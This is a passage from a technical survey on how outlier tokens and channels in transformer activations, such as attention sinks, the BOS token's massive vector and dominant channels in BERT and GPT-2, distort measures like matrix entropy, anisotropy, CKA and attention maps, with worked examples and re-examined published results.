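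The alignment α is 0 if all the other vectors are perpendicular to the first and 1 if they all lie along the same line as it. The theorem states that

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

The largest squared singular value σ₁² is the maximum of ‖Xv‖² over all unit vectors v, so any particular v gives a lower bound. When v points along x₀, the first row contributes its full squared length M. Every other row contributes the part of its squared length that lies along x₀, and these parts add up to αR. Therefore σ₁² ≥ M + αR.

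The total squared length is M + R. Dividing by it and writing c for M/R gives a lower bound on the largest share p₁:

p₁ ≥ p, where p = (c + α)/(c + 1)

The entropy is highest when the remaining share, 1 − p, is spread evenly over the other r − 1 singular values, where r is the number of nonzero ones. This gives an upper bound:

H ≤ −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p) log(r − 1)

In the example, M is 1,000,000, R is 9,900 and α is 0, so c is 101.01 and p is 101.01/102.01 = 0.990. With r = 100, the three terms of the entropy bound are 0.010, 0.045 and 0.045, which add up to 0.10 nats. The maximum entropy for 100 tokens is log 100 = 4.61 nats. Because the vectors are perpendicular, the largest share and the entropy equal their bounds.

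The entropy is almost zero even though the other 99 vectors are as varied as possible. This example does not show whether ordinary tokens are also compressed in real middle layers.

The result also depends on the length of the text. With 1,000 tokens instead of 100, c drops to 10, the first token's share drops to 0.91, and the entropy rises to 0.93 nats, although the vectors are of the same kind. A difference in entropy between short and long prompts can therefore be due to length alone.

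The alignment α has little effect on p when a single vector is extreme. *OrthoRank* (2025) reports that ordinary tokens gradually turn towards the sink token in deeper layers. If each ordinary token had a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the sink token, α would be 0.09 and p would rise only from 0.990 to 0.991.

α matters when there are two extreme tokens. Suppose a period later in the prompt also has length 1,000. M is still 1,000,000, but R is now 1,009,800. If the two extreme vectors are perpendicular, the largest share is about 0.50. If they point the same way, α is 0.99 and the share is at least 0.995. The second case seems more typical. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) found that, in a speech recognition model built on Llama, later sink tokens aligned closely with the BOS token from layer 2 onwards.

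### What common corrections do

Taking a median over individual tokens protects a statistic from extreme values. The median length stays at 10 even with several extreme tokens in the sample. Taking the median after averaging each prompt's tokens does not help. If every prompt's mean vector includes the first token, the median similarity between those means is still 0.99.

**Centring** means subtracting the mean vector from every token. In the example, the mean consists almost entirely of one hundredth of the first token's vector, which has length 10. Subtracting it shortens the first token only from 1,000 to 990, and the largest share remains 0.99. It also gives every ordinary token a new component of length 10 pointing away from the first token. Centring therefore raises the cosine similarity between ordinary tokens from 0 to 0.50.

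Centring works better on the mean vectors of whole prompts. If the prompts have equal lengths, each mean contains the same multiple of the first token's vector, so subtracting the average over many prompts removes it. If the lengths vary, the multiple also varies, and part of it remains after the subtraction.

Normalizing scales each vector to length 1. This reduces the first token's share of a prompt's total squared length from 99% to 1%, and the similarity between the two prompts' mean vectors from 0.99 to 0.01. However, nearly the same first-token vector still appears in every prompt.

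Suppose researchers pool 1,000 such prompts and each vector has 4,096 entries. The 99,000 ordinary vectors spread over all 4,096 dimensions, which gives each direction a total squared length of about 24. The 1,000 first-token vectors point in a single direction and raise its total to about 1,024. This is only 1% of the total across all directions but 42 times the average for the others, so it is still the first component in an uncentred principal component analysis. Averaging makes this direction more prominent, because the ordinary vectors largely cancel out while the first-token vectors do not. The mean vectors of two separate sets of 1,000 prompts have a cosine similarity of 0.91 even after normalization. In real data, ordinary vectors also share some directions, so the first token's direction would stand out less.

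The choice of centre matters when vectors are both centred and normalized. Subtracting the ordinary mean from the vectors in the example and then normalizing them leaves about half of the total squared length along one direction. Spherical principal component analysis, an established robust method, uses the same two steps, but *RobPy* (2024) recommends a robust centre such as the spatial median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. The first token shifts the spatial median by only about 0.1, compared with 10 for the mean. Spherical principal component analysis is better for finding directions than for measuring their importance, because normalization changes the eigenvalues (*A generalized spatial sign covariance matrix*, 2018).

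**Standardization** subtracts the mean of each channel (one entry of the vector, across all tokens) and divides by its standard deviation. If the first token's whole length lies in one channel, that channel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 99.5. The first token's value of 1,000 then becomes 9.95, the highest possible for one value among 100, and the token no longer dominates. But the ordinary tokens' values in this channel also shrink by a factor of about 100, which hides any differences between them.

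Averaging each position separately confines the first token's effect to position 0, unless a later step averages across positions. It does little to protect against extreme tokens whose position varies. If one prompt in 20 has a period at position 7 whose vector has length 1,000, and the other vectors at that position have length 10, the average length there is 59.5.

Sampling only the last token avoids position 0 in any prompt longer than one token, but the last token's vector can be extreme too. In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) measured how many dimensions the vectors occupy at the ends of 1,000 texts, using one sample made up entirely of final periods and another of tokens fourth from the end. They normalized every vector because the measure is sensitive to outliers, and this made the estimates for Mistral more stable.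 Extreme vectors at the periods may be the reason, since Sun, Chen and colleagues list an earlier Mistral model among those with massive activations on delimiters.

### Comparing two sets of vectors

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a common measure of how similarly two layers or two models represent the same inputs. It compares the pattern of similarities between inputs in one set of activations with the pattern in the other, and it equals 1 if the two sets differ only by a rotation and an overall scale.

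*Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) proves that moving a single point far enough can make CKA fall sharply, even though CKA centres the data first. For example, if one set contains 100 perpendicular vectors of length 10, and a second set is identical except that its first vector has length 1,000, the CKA between them is only 0.10. Conversely, if both sets have an extreme vector for the same input, CKA is close to 1 almost regardless of the other vectors.

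Similarity measures based on rank order limit the effect of one extreme vector. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) counts how often two sets of representations agree on whether input A is closer to B or to C. One token among 100 takes part in only 3% of these comparisons, and the paper proves that including it therefore changes the score by at most 0.03, however extreme the token is.

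### One extreme token or one large channel

An extreme token is an outlier row in the matrix of activation vectors. An outlier column is a channel with large values at most or all tokens, like the oversized entry in Bird-MAE. If 100 perpendicular vectors of length 10 each gain an entry of 30 in the same new channel, any two of them then have a cosine similarity of 900/1,000 = 0.90, even though no token is extreme.

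| Treatment | Outlier row: cosine between ordinary tokens | Outlier row: largest share | Outlier column: cosine between tokens | Outlier column: largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Drop the first token | 0 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Normalize each vector | 0 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Centre | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |

Centring removes the column completely because its value is constant, but in real models the value often varies between tokens. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that a single channel accounted for more than 99% of the average cosine similarity in two layers of the language model XLNet. Removing the top channel in the final layer changed the similarities between tokens so much that the values before and after shared only 2.8% of their variance. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardization, which also brought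 the similarities closer to human judgements of word meaning.

Sun, Chen and colleagues looked for massive activations and outlier columns in the same models. They counted a channel as an outlier column if, in more than 90 of 100 texts, its values exceeded 6 at more than 6% of tokens and in more than a quarter of layers. LLaMA2-7B had 10 such channels and LLaMA2-13B had 25, and none contained massive activations. The 6% threshold partly guarantees this, because a channel that is large at only one or two tokens cannot reach it. But the result does show that the channels with massive activations are not also large at many other tokens.

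The two kinds can overlap in other models. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found that certain channels in GPT-2 were large at every position and largest at the first. They retrained a 130-million-parameter version with two changes, softmax-1 and OrthoAdam. Softmax-1 adds 1 to the softmax denominator so that a head's weights can add up to less than 1. OrthoAdam is a training algorithm that computes its running averages of the gradients in a rotated coordinate system so that it does not favour particular channels. The table lists the largest activation, averaged over layers.

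| Training | First token | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7,018 | 1,015 |
| Softmax-1 | 1,134 | 968 |
| OrthoAdam | 4,285 | 433 |
| Both | 318 | 262 |

Softmax-1 mainly reduced the row and OrthoAdam had a larger proportional effect on the column, so Kaul and colleagues conclude that the two problems are unrelated. Their Llama model of the same size fits this conclusion less well. OrthoAdam alone had no effect in that model, but adding it to softmax-1 reduced the largest activation at other tokens from 1,230 to 157.

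Engineers who compress models into low-precision numbers also treat rows (tokens) and columns (channels) differently. Rotating the vectors spreads the large values in one channel across many channels, but it doesn't change any vector's length, so a token with an extremely long vector still has one after rotation. *PrefixQuant* (2024) instead isolates the extreme values in selected tokens placed before the input.

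Dropping the first token is not enough when a sample contains both kinds of outlier. After excluding position 0, Cárdenas Piepereit compared Qwen2-0.5B with FLAN-T5, which has a different design, and found that two similarity measures gave opposite results. In the middle layers, CKA was at most 0.015 for the trained models and above 0.8 for versions with random weights, which would mean that training had destroyed the similarity. A measure based on nearest neighbours was higher for the trained models, at 0.18 to 0.30, than for the random ones, at 0.05 to 0.06. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the CKA result to a few oversized channels but did not test this by removing them.

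## Published findings on representation geometry, recomputed

Several well-known claims about activation vectors rest on averages, similarities or spectra that a few tokens or channels can dominate. When researchers repeat the calculation without those tokens or channels, the claimed effect may disappear, shrink or stay the same. The original statistic may also turn out to be correct but describe one token or channel rather than the whole layer.

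### Anisotropy in BERT and its relatives

In 2019, Ethayarajh reported that the activation vectors of transformer language models are strongly anisotropic in every layer after the input. In the final layer of GPT-2, the vectors for any two words pointed in almost the same direction. Researchers took this to mean that the vectors occupy a narrow cone and leave most of the space unused.

Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, looked for the cause in individual channels. They ran thousands of film-review sentences and online questions through BERT, a model that reads text in both directions and learns by filling in masked words, and its close relative RoBERTa. In BERT's base version, which has 768 channels, channel 557 held the smallest value in 96.6% of vectors. In RoBERTa, channel 588 held the largest value in every vector,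 and channel 77 held the smallest in 88.2%.

Luo and colleagues then set these channels to zero, which they call clipping, and compared random tokens from 1,000 pairs of sentences. Before clipping, RoBERTa's average cosine similarity was above 0.5 in nearly every layer. After clipping, both models were close to isotropic, although they report this only in a plot.

Timkey and van Schijndel give exact figures for four models. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per channel, so they averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens to find how much each channel contributes. They also removed the channels that contributed most and measured how well the remaining channels' similarities predicted the original ones. The table lists one strongly anisotropic layer from each model. In the last two columns, 1 means removal left the pattern of similarities unchanged, and 0 means none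 of it remained.

| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from top channel | Share from top three | Shared variance, one removed | Shared variance, three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.12 | 0.15 |

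A large channel with the same value at every token raises all similarities but hardly affects which pairs look most alike. A large channel that varies across tokens can also change that ranking. The top channel in GPT-2 mostly raises the average similarity, while the one in BERT almost entirely determines which pairs look similar.

The table also allows a rough estimate of the anisotropy that remains after removing the top three channels. In GPT-2's last layer, the other channels contribute only 0.025 to the average cosine similarity of 0.885, but removing the top three also shortens the vectors, which raises the cosine similarity of what remains. If the top three were constant, they would hold about 86% of each vector's squared length, and the remaining channels would have an average cosine of about 0.025/0.14 = 0.18. The same estimate gives 0.10 for BERT and 0.14 for RoBERTa. These values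 are probably somewhat too low, because the top channels do vary and so hold more of the squared length. They are still close to the 0.10 to 0.13 that Timkey and van Schijndel measured in Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word a single vector regardless of context.

The first token has almost no effect on these averages. The inputs were 128 tokens long, so only 1.6% of random pairs include a first token. If every such pair had a cosine of 1 and the other pairs averaged zero, the overall average would be only 0.016.

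Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) confirm in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* that anisotropy persists among ordinary tokens. They put a special token at position 0 of every input, so ordinary tokens never appeared there, and computed an average vector for each of the 1,000 most common tokens. In GPT-2's last layer, the centre of these averages is 379 from the origin, and the averages are about 115 from the centre. Two of them would therefore have a cosine similarity of roughly 379²/(379² + 115²) = 0.92.

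These controls show that random tokens have high cosine similarity mostly because of one to three channels. Those channels matter less to the models than their size suggests. When Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed individual channels and measured the change in the predicted words, the channels that dominated similarity did not dominate the predictions, though the mismatch was smaller in BERT's final layer.

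### Whether the outlier channels come from position

The input to BERT's first layer is the sum of a token vector, a learned position vector and a vector for the token's text segment. Luo and colleagues found an extreme value in channel 557 of the first position vector, but not in the other position vectors or in the token or segment vectors. The first position always holds the same special token, so this outlier begins at the boundary. After the first normalization, it appears at every token.

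Luo and colleagues attribute the spread to the learned rescaling in the normalization step, which is unusually large for channel 557. This explanation is incomplete because rescaling can enlarge a value already present at one position but cannot copy it to another. Normalization in these models also adds a learned constant to each channel, which could create the same outlier at every position. In RoBERTa, this constant is very large for channel 588. RoBERTa's outlier also already extends beyond the boundary at the input, where channel 588 has the largest value in 99.8% of the position vectors from the fourth onwards.

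Luo and colleagues also trained a linear probe to predict each token's position. They measured each channel's contribution to the predictions by multiplying the channel's value by its probe weight and taking the absolute value. The outlier channels contributed the most. But the probe had no constant term, and a channel with a large, nearly constant value can serve as one. A high contribution therefore does not prove that the channel carries information about position.

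The most direct evidence comes from Luo and colleagues, who trained two RoBERTa models from scratch on Wikipedia, one with position vectors and one without. Channel 81 held the largest value in 82.6% of the first model's vectors (the channel number depends on the random starting weights), while no channel stood out in the second model.

The two models differ in how well they predict text as well as in their outliers. Perplexity was 4.3 with position vectors and 354.0 without them. RoBERTa has no causal mask, so without position vectors it has no information about word order. The outliers may have vanished because the model had no position information, or because it learned so little. A fairer comparison would use a model that receives word order in another way and predicts text about equally well.

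XLNet encodes the distances between tokens and has no separate vector for each position, yet one of its channels averages 180.0 in the final layer. The other channels average −0.084, with a standard deviation of 0.77. Position vectors are clearly involved in the outliers of BERT and RoBERTa, but a model can develop outlier channels without them.

Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, propose a different origin, the frequency of words in the training data. For each token, they measured the average distance of its input embedding from its own mean across many training checkpoints. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, common tokens stayed closer to their means than rare ones, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and log frequency. The pattern was weak or absent in EuroBERT, where the correlations were −0.2 and 0.1 for two model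 sizes. Bernas and colleagues suggest that EuroBERT's balanced mixture of languages and different training task reduce the effect.

Bernas and colleagues theorize that the vectors lie near a curved surface. If common tokens hardly move, the data show little of the curvature, and training strengthens the directions that run along the surface. To test this, they extracted such directions from activations during training and compared them with the gradients that update the weights. The extracted directions accounted for much more of the gradients' anisotropy than an equal number of control directions did.

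A token has the same input embedding at every position, so boundary positions cannot explain the frequency correlation. However, neither the correlation nor the gradient test measures how much cosine similarity would remain without the dominant channels. The theory may explain why training favours certain directions even if most of the similarity comes from a few channels.

### How much context changes a word's vector

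Using the same kind of measurement, Ethayarajh also claimed that in later layers, the vectors of the same word in different sentences were hardly more similar than those of unrelated words. This suggested that context changes a word's vector almost completely.

A dominant channel exaggerates this effect. Suppose that, in the ordinary channels, two uses of the same word have a cosine similarity of 0.6 and two unrelated words have a similarity of 0. If a constant outlier channel then accounts for 90% of every vector's squared length, the similarities become 0.96 and 0.90. The gap shrinks from 0.6 to 0.06, although the ordinary channels have not changed.

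Luo and colleagues measured this gap for 1,000 words that each appeared in at least ten sentences. The gap widened after clipping, so they conclude that earlier measurements could overstate the influence of context. Timkey and van Schijndel repeated Ethayarajh's analyses with and without the dominant channels and found the results extremely sensitive to those channels.

If clipping removes noise, it should also help separate a word's meanings. Luo and colleagues took 5,428 pairs of sentences that share a word and predicted that the word had the same meaning whenever its two vectors were similar enough. Clipping raised the best accuracy from 67.5% to 68.4% in BERT and from 69.0% to 69.9% in RoBERTa, or about 49 more correct pairs in each model. They chose the best layer and threshold using the same pairs, so this small gain is weak evidence. Clipping made no difference in three tasks where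 they trained the models on labelled examples.

Adler and colleagues approach the question through variance. They calculated the share of total variance that a token's identity explains:

η² = 1 − (variance among vectors of the same token) / (total variance)

At the input to GPT-2, word identity explains 40% of the variance. The input is the sum of a token vector and a position vector, so two occurrences of the same word can differ only by position, and position explains the remaining 60%. When every channel is given equal weight, word identity explains 90% and position only 10%, which means that most of the positional variance is in a few channels.

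The same correction had the opposite effect in Gemma-2-2B. Giving the channels equal weight at the input to layer 4 lowered the share from 0.52 to 0.32. The model's high-variance channels help distinguish tokens, so reducing their weight discards useful information.

With equal weights, the share still falls with depth, from 0.90 to about 0.25 in GPT-2 and from 0.85 to about 0.15 in Gemma-2-2B. The controls therefore weaken the claim that context almost completely changes a word's vector, but vectors still become more specific to their context in later layers.

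### Low entropy in the middle layers

Skean and colleagues reported in 2025 that matrix-based entropy drops sharply in a model's middle layers and then recovers. They also found that these layers work especially well for tasks such as classifying and retrieving text. They suggested that the model compresses its input there by discarding irrelevant detail.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared the entropy with the length of the BOS token's vector in six models, using 7,500 mathematics problems with their solutions. The entropy fell in the same layers where the BOS vector became extremely long. Layer-to-layer changes in the two quantities had an average correlation of −0.9. The pattern was very similar for code, web text and other mathematics problems. In Pythia models, both effects appeared after about 1,000 training steps and persisted.

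The correlation is not independent evidence of compression, because the BOS vector is one of the rows used to calculate the entropy. By the theorem described earlier, a row with a large enough norm forces the entropy down whatever the other rows contain.

The recovery in the last layers can have the same cause. If a text has 200 tokens whose vectors are all perpendicular, and all but the BOS vector have the same length, the entropy is 0.004 bits when the BOS vector is 1,000 times as long as the others. The entropy rises to 6.0 bits, out of a maximum of 7.6, when the BOS vector is ten times as long, even though the other vectors are no more varied. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report a ratio above 1,000 in the middle layers and below 10 near the end, so this range is realistic.

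The entropy depends only on the length of the BOS vector relative to the ordinary vectors, and the models reach low entropy in the middle layers in two ways. In most of the models, the BOS vector grows early and the ordinary vectors catch up later. In Gemma 7B, all the vectors are long from the start, and the ordinary ones shrink before growing again.

#### Removing the extreme vector

In Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues' deletion experiment on LLaMA3 8B, described earlier, the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of 0.02, and the BOS vector stayed no more than twice as long as the others.

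In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the extreme vector forms in more than one stage. Deleting one stage reversed part of the drop in entropy, and deleting all of them eliminated it. In another test on Pythia 410M, the researchers capped the size of the extreme entries. According to the paper's text, lower caps raised the entropy, consistent with the theorem, but the figure caption describes the opposite.

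How much compression remains in LLaMA3 8B depends on what the figure of 0.4 to 0.5 means. If it is in bits, the remaining entropy is very low. In a 200-token text, an entropy of 0.5 bits requires one direction to hold between 89% and 96% of the total squared length. The shortened BOS vector could supply at most 2% of the total, so nearly all of that direction's share would come from ordinary tokens.

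The paper also labels the quantity in its main plots "normalized entropy", which usually means a fraction of the maximum. On that scale, 0.5 would be 3.8 bits for 200 tokens, equivalent to an even spread over about 14 directions. The ordinary tokens would then be far more varied.

Even the lower reading would not prove that the model discards information. The entropy calculation does not subtract the mean, so an outlier channel shared by all tokens would also produce a dominant direction. The BERT and GPT-2 results show that such channels are common.

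Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues do not report the entropy of the unaltered model computed without the BOS row, which would be a cleaner control. Their deletion redirects much of the model's attention. Between 85% and 100% of heads had a sink at the BOS token before the change, and none did afterwards.

#### Whether the compression is useful

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues interpret the low entropy as part of how the model works. They propose that early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers compress it, and late layers refine it to predict the next word.

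They support this by comparing performance at different depths. Linear classifiers trained on activations were most accurate at 25% to 75% of the model's depth. On a set of 32 tasks that use a model's vectors to represent texts, layers in this range performed 10% to 20% better than early or late ones. Next-word prediction, in contrast, improved through the last layer. When the researchers read answers to multiple-choice questions directly from intermediate layers, accuracy stayed nearly flat until about halfway through the model.

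These results show that middle layers are useful for representing texts, but not that low entropy is the reason. Many things change between the early and late layers, and a match in depth is not enough to tell which of them matters. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that a low-dimensional space makes classification easier, but the entropy mostly reflects the BOS token, so it is a poor measure of how many dimensions the other tokens use. Training the same classifiers on the altered model, which has higher entropy, would test more directly whether low entropy helps.

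Whether the extreme vector helps attention heads switch off is a separate question, and the evidence on it does not depend on entropy. For now, the controls trace the original finding to the BOS token but do not settle whether ordinary tokens are also compressed.

### Effective dimension in protein models

A protein language model is a transformer that learns from sequences of amino acids instead of words. *Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models* (Beshkov and Malthe-Sørenssen, 2025) examines how two such models, ESM2 and Ankh, represent 1,098 proteins. Its erratum corrects an earlier version that had included the beginning-of-sequence token for ESM2 and the end-of-sequence token for Ankh. Both tokens had much longer vectors than the amino acids.

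The study treats the vectors of one protein as points along a curve, in the order of the amino acids. It then asks how many independent ways the curves of different proteins vary. The measure is the effective dimension:

λ_eff = (Σλₖ)² / Σλₖ²

The λₖ are the variances along the principal directions. Ten equal variances give an effective dimension of 10. Adding one direction with 90 times the variance of each of the others reduces it to 1.2.

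The effective dimension is higher in the corrected results than in the earlier version, but it still rises in the first layers and falls towards the end. The paper gives the old and new values only as plots, so the exact size of the correction is hard to state.

The study's method of comparing curves suggests why one token could have this effect. It replaces each point on a curve with the direction of travel there, multiplied by the square root of the speed. The squared length of the result equals the length of the path. If neighbouring amino acids are one unit apart and the step from the BOS token to the first amino acid is 100 units, that step makes up about half of the path in a protein of 100 amino acids, but only about a fifth in one of 400. Proteins would then differ along one strong direction only because of their lengths, which would lower the effective dimension.

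In a second analysis in the same paper, Beshkov and Malthe-Sørenssen compared each amino acid's nearest neighbours in the model's activation space with its nearest neighbours in the folded protein. The two agreed best for neighbourhoods of about two and about eight amino acids. The erratum reports that the boundary tokens had no significant effect on these results. One would expect this of a measure based on nearest neighbours, because a very distant point is seldom among them.

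The correction therefore changes the values of the effective dimension but not its rise and fall or the neighbourhood results. Extreme boundary vectors also occur in models without a causal mask. ESM2 has them, although it learns by filling in masked amino acids and its first token can therefore attend to the whole sequence.

### Growth of vector length in GPT-2-XL

The first token did not affect the original measurement, mentioned earlier, of about 4.5% growth per layer in GPT-2-XL's ordinary vectors, because the averages excluded position 0.

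Including position 0 could have hidden the growth. Suppose that in a ten-token prompt, the first vector's length stays at 3,000 while the other nine each grow from 100 to 104.5. The average length then rises only 1%, from 390 to 394.

Two further tests do not depend on the choice of positions. The researchers fed random vectors of a fixed size into each feed-forward block, and from layer 30 to layer 43 the outputs grew at the same rate as in normal use. The matrices that determine what the attention heads add to the residual stream also grow at about this rate. So later layers seem to produce larger outputs because of their weights, not only because their inputs differ. The random inputs produced larger outputs than real text did, so the first test supports the growth rate but does not reproduce the actual output lengths.

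### An exclusion test that cleared the suspected tokens

Removing punctuation or line breaks suspected of distorting a result sometimes makes no difference, as Adler and colleagues found when predicting how a token's average vector changes from layer to layer.

They first measured how much attention each kind of token pays to every other kind, on average, over a large collection of web text. For a head, let P_st be the average attention from token s to token t, and let v(c_t) be the value vector calculated from token t's average activation vector c_t. The head's predicted contribution to token s is then

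ẑ_s = Σₜ P_st v(c_t)

Adler and colleagues started from the input embeddings, added these contributions, applied the feed-forward block, and repeated the calculation through every layer. They compared the predicted averages with measured ones after subtracting the overall mean from each set. The average cosine similarity across layers was 0.907 in GPT-2, 0.830 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.816 in Qwen3-14B.

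The method failed in Llama-3.2-3B. Errors grew 17-fold in a single feed-forward block near the start of the model, and the predicted vectors spread up to 4.9 times too far from their mean. Of the 50 tokens whose errors grew the most, 43 were line breaks, punctuation marks or similar boundary tokens. Such tokens often have extreme vectors, so they were an obvious possible cause.

Adler and colleagues therefore repeated the whole analysis without 67 kinds of line breaks, spaces and punctuation marks. For the single-layer accuracy in the table, each prediction starts from the previous layer's measured vectors, so errors cannot accumulate.

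| Model | Measure | All tracked tokens | Without structural tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Average cosine through all layers | 0.499 | 0.426 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Largest overestimate of spread | 4.9 times | 5.2 times |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Single-layer accuracy | 0.858 | 0.852 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Average cosine through all layers | 0.719 | 0.615 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Largest overestimate of spread | 1.70 times | 1.45 times |
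| Llama-3.1-8B | Single-layer accuracy | 0.837 | 0.827 |

The failure in Llama-3.2-3B remained after the exclusion. The largest errors moved to other common words, such as "but", "is" and "the". The ten worst tokens accounted for 53% of the total squared error before the exclusion and 54% after it. The repeated analysis used half as much text, which may account for part of the lower cosine values.

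Other checks also found no artifact from boundary tokens. In the channels that carry massive activations, boundary tokens had a median value of 0.71, compared with 0.73 for content words. Capitalized words usually begin a sentence, so another check compared 77 pairs such as "The" and "the". Median error growth was the same for both forms, although individual pairs differed widely.

The problem came from about 25 of the block's 8,192 hidden units. These units respond very unevenly to their input, so the block's output for an average vector is far from the average of its outputs. The 25 units accounted for 94.7% of the error growth that a linear approximation could not explain, compared with 0.1% for 25 random units.

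The exclusion test removed the structural tokens only from the set whose averages the method predicts. They stayed in the texts and could still influence other tokens. Both versions also handled position 0 separately, so the test does not measure the effect of including the first token.

Outlier channels did affect another result in the same study. To test whether the method needs each layer's own attention pattern, Adler and colleagues replaced these patterns with their average over all layers. In Qwen3-14B, the average cosine fell from 0.816 to 0.114, which suggests that the differences between layers are essential.

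They then repeated the comparison with 53 of the model's 5,120 channels held at their average measured values. These were channels whose typical size exceeded 15 times the median in at least one layer. The method scored 0.826 with each layer's own pattern and 0.622 with the averaged one, so the advantage shrank from 0.70 to 0.20. Normalization explains much of the change, because an error in one of the largest channels alters all the others when the values are normalized. Layer-specific attention still predicts better, but most of its apparent advantage came from errors in these 53 channels.

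## Attention maps as evidence, re-examined

An attention map is a grid of attention weights, with a row for each attending token and a column for each token it can attend to. Researchers have often taken a large weight to mean that the model uses information from the token in that column. This is usually a mistake for attention sinks, because the head multiplies each weight by a value vector, and a sink's value vector is often close to zero.

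### Weight and contribution

Suppose a head attends to three tokens, and the first is a sink.

| Token | Attention weight | Value vector | Weight times value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | (0, 0.1) | (0, 0.09) |
| Second | 0.06 | (2, 0) | (0.12, 0) |
| Third | 0.04 | (1, 0) | (0.04, 0) |

The output is (0.16, 0.09). The first token gets 90% of the attention but contributes a vector of length 0.09. The other two tokens together contribute a vector of length 0.16, though they would hardly be visible in an attention map.

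How far this applies to real models depends on how short the sink's value vector is. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes the vector as near zero. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues measured its length in five models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026). The median was between 0.05 and 0.30 times the length of a typical value vector in the same head.

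If the other value vectors all have the same length and direction, a sink with a ratio of 0.05 must receive 95% of the attention to contribute as much as they do combined, and a sink with a ratio of 0.30 must receive 77%. In some heads, then, the sink supplies most of the output, but that output is still small. If the sink is a first token with a massive activation, the output is also almost the same for every text.

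### Separator tokens in BERT

BERT's input begins with a special classification token and has a separator token after each passage. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran 1,000 Wikipedia segments through the model, each with up to 128 tokens and two separators. In layers 6 to 10, the separators received more than half of the attention, compared with about 1/64 if it were spread evenly. Early layers attended heavily to the classification token, and the last layers to periods and commas.

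Clark and colleagues suggested that a head attends to the separator when its function does not apply to the current word. In one head, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. Clark and colleagues doubted that the separator collects a summary of the passage for other heads to use, because separators gave more than 90% of their own attention to themselves and each other.

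They also calculated how much a small change in each attention weight would affect the model's loss. From layer 5 onwards, this gradient was very small for the separators. A short value vector would produce this result, because the gradient for an attention weight is the dot product of the token's value vector with the gradient for the head's output.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the vectors directly. They wrote the output at position i as

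yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight and f(xⱼ) is token j's value vector after the head's output matrix has mapped it back to the size of the residual stream. They then replaced the weight αᵢⱼ with the length ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖ as the measure of how much token j contributes.

On 992 Wikipedia sequences, the separators, the classification token and punctuation had large attention weights but generally small contributions. For separators, the rank correlation between the weight and the length of f(x) was −0.69, so vectors that received more attention tended to be shorter. The correlation was −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for periods and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens.

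Ordinary words show a related effect. Common words had shorter vectors than rare ones, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between vector length and frequency rank (rank 1 is the most common word). Attention weight had almost no correlation with frequency rank, at 0.06. Excluding special tokens and punctuation changed the correlations to 0.69 for length and 0.28 for attention weight. An attention map can therefore exaggerate the role of common words even after a researcher has removed every sink.

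Kobayashi and colleagues also tested whether the corrected measure is more useful. They trained a German-to-English translation model five times and used its attention to predict which German word corresponds to each English word. In the best layer, the average error rate was 29.8% with attention weights and 25.0% with the corrected measure.

In that test, the researchers matched German words to the English word the model was reading. When they instead used the English word it was producing, contributions again had the lower error rate in the best layer, at 41.4% against 47.7%. But the layer with the largest average contribution had an error rate of 83.0%. A large contribution means that a head adds a lot to the output, but it doesn't show what the addition is for.

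Some findings do not depend on how researchers treat the special tokens. Clark and colleagues tested whether heads track grammar by taking the word with the most attention as the head's prediction. The best head for direct objects found the right verb 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for always choosing the word two places earlier. Clark and colleagues ignored the special tokens in these tests and report that doing so made no significant difference for most heads. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) nevertheless warns against drawing conclusions from attention between words alone if attention to special tokens plays an important role in the model.

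#### Adding the feed-forward block

The vector entering a feed-forward block already mixes information from several tokens, and the block can amplify one token's part of the mixture and shrink another's. In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) extended the contribution measure to include this step. Because the block is nonlinear, they divided its output among the input tokens with integrated gradients, which adds up gradients as the input grows from zero to its actual value.

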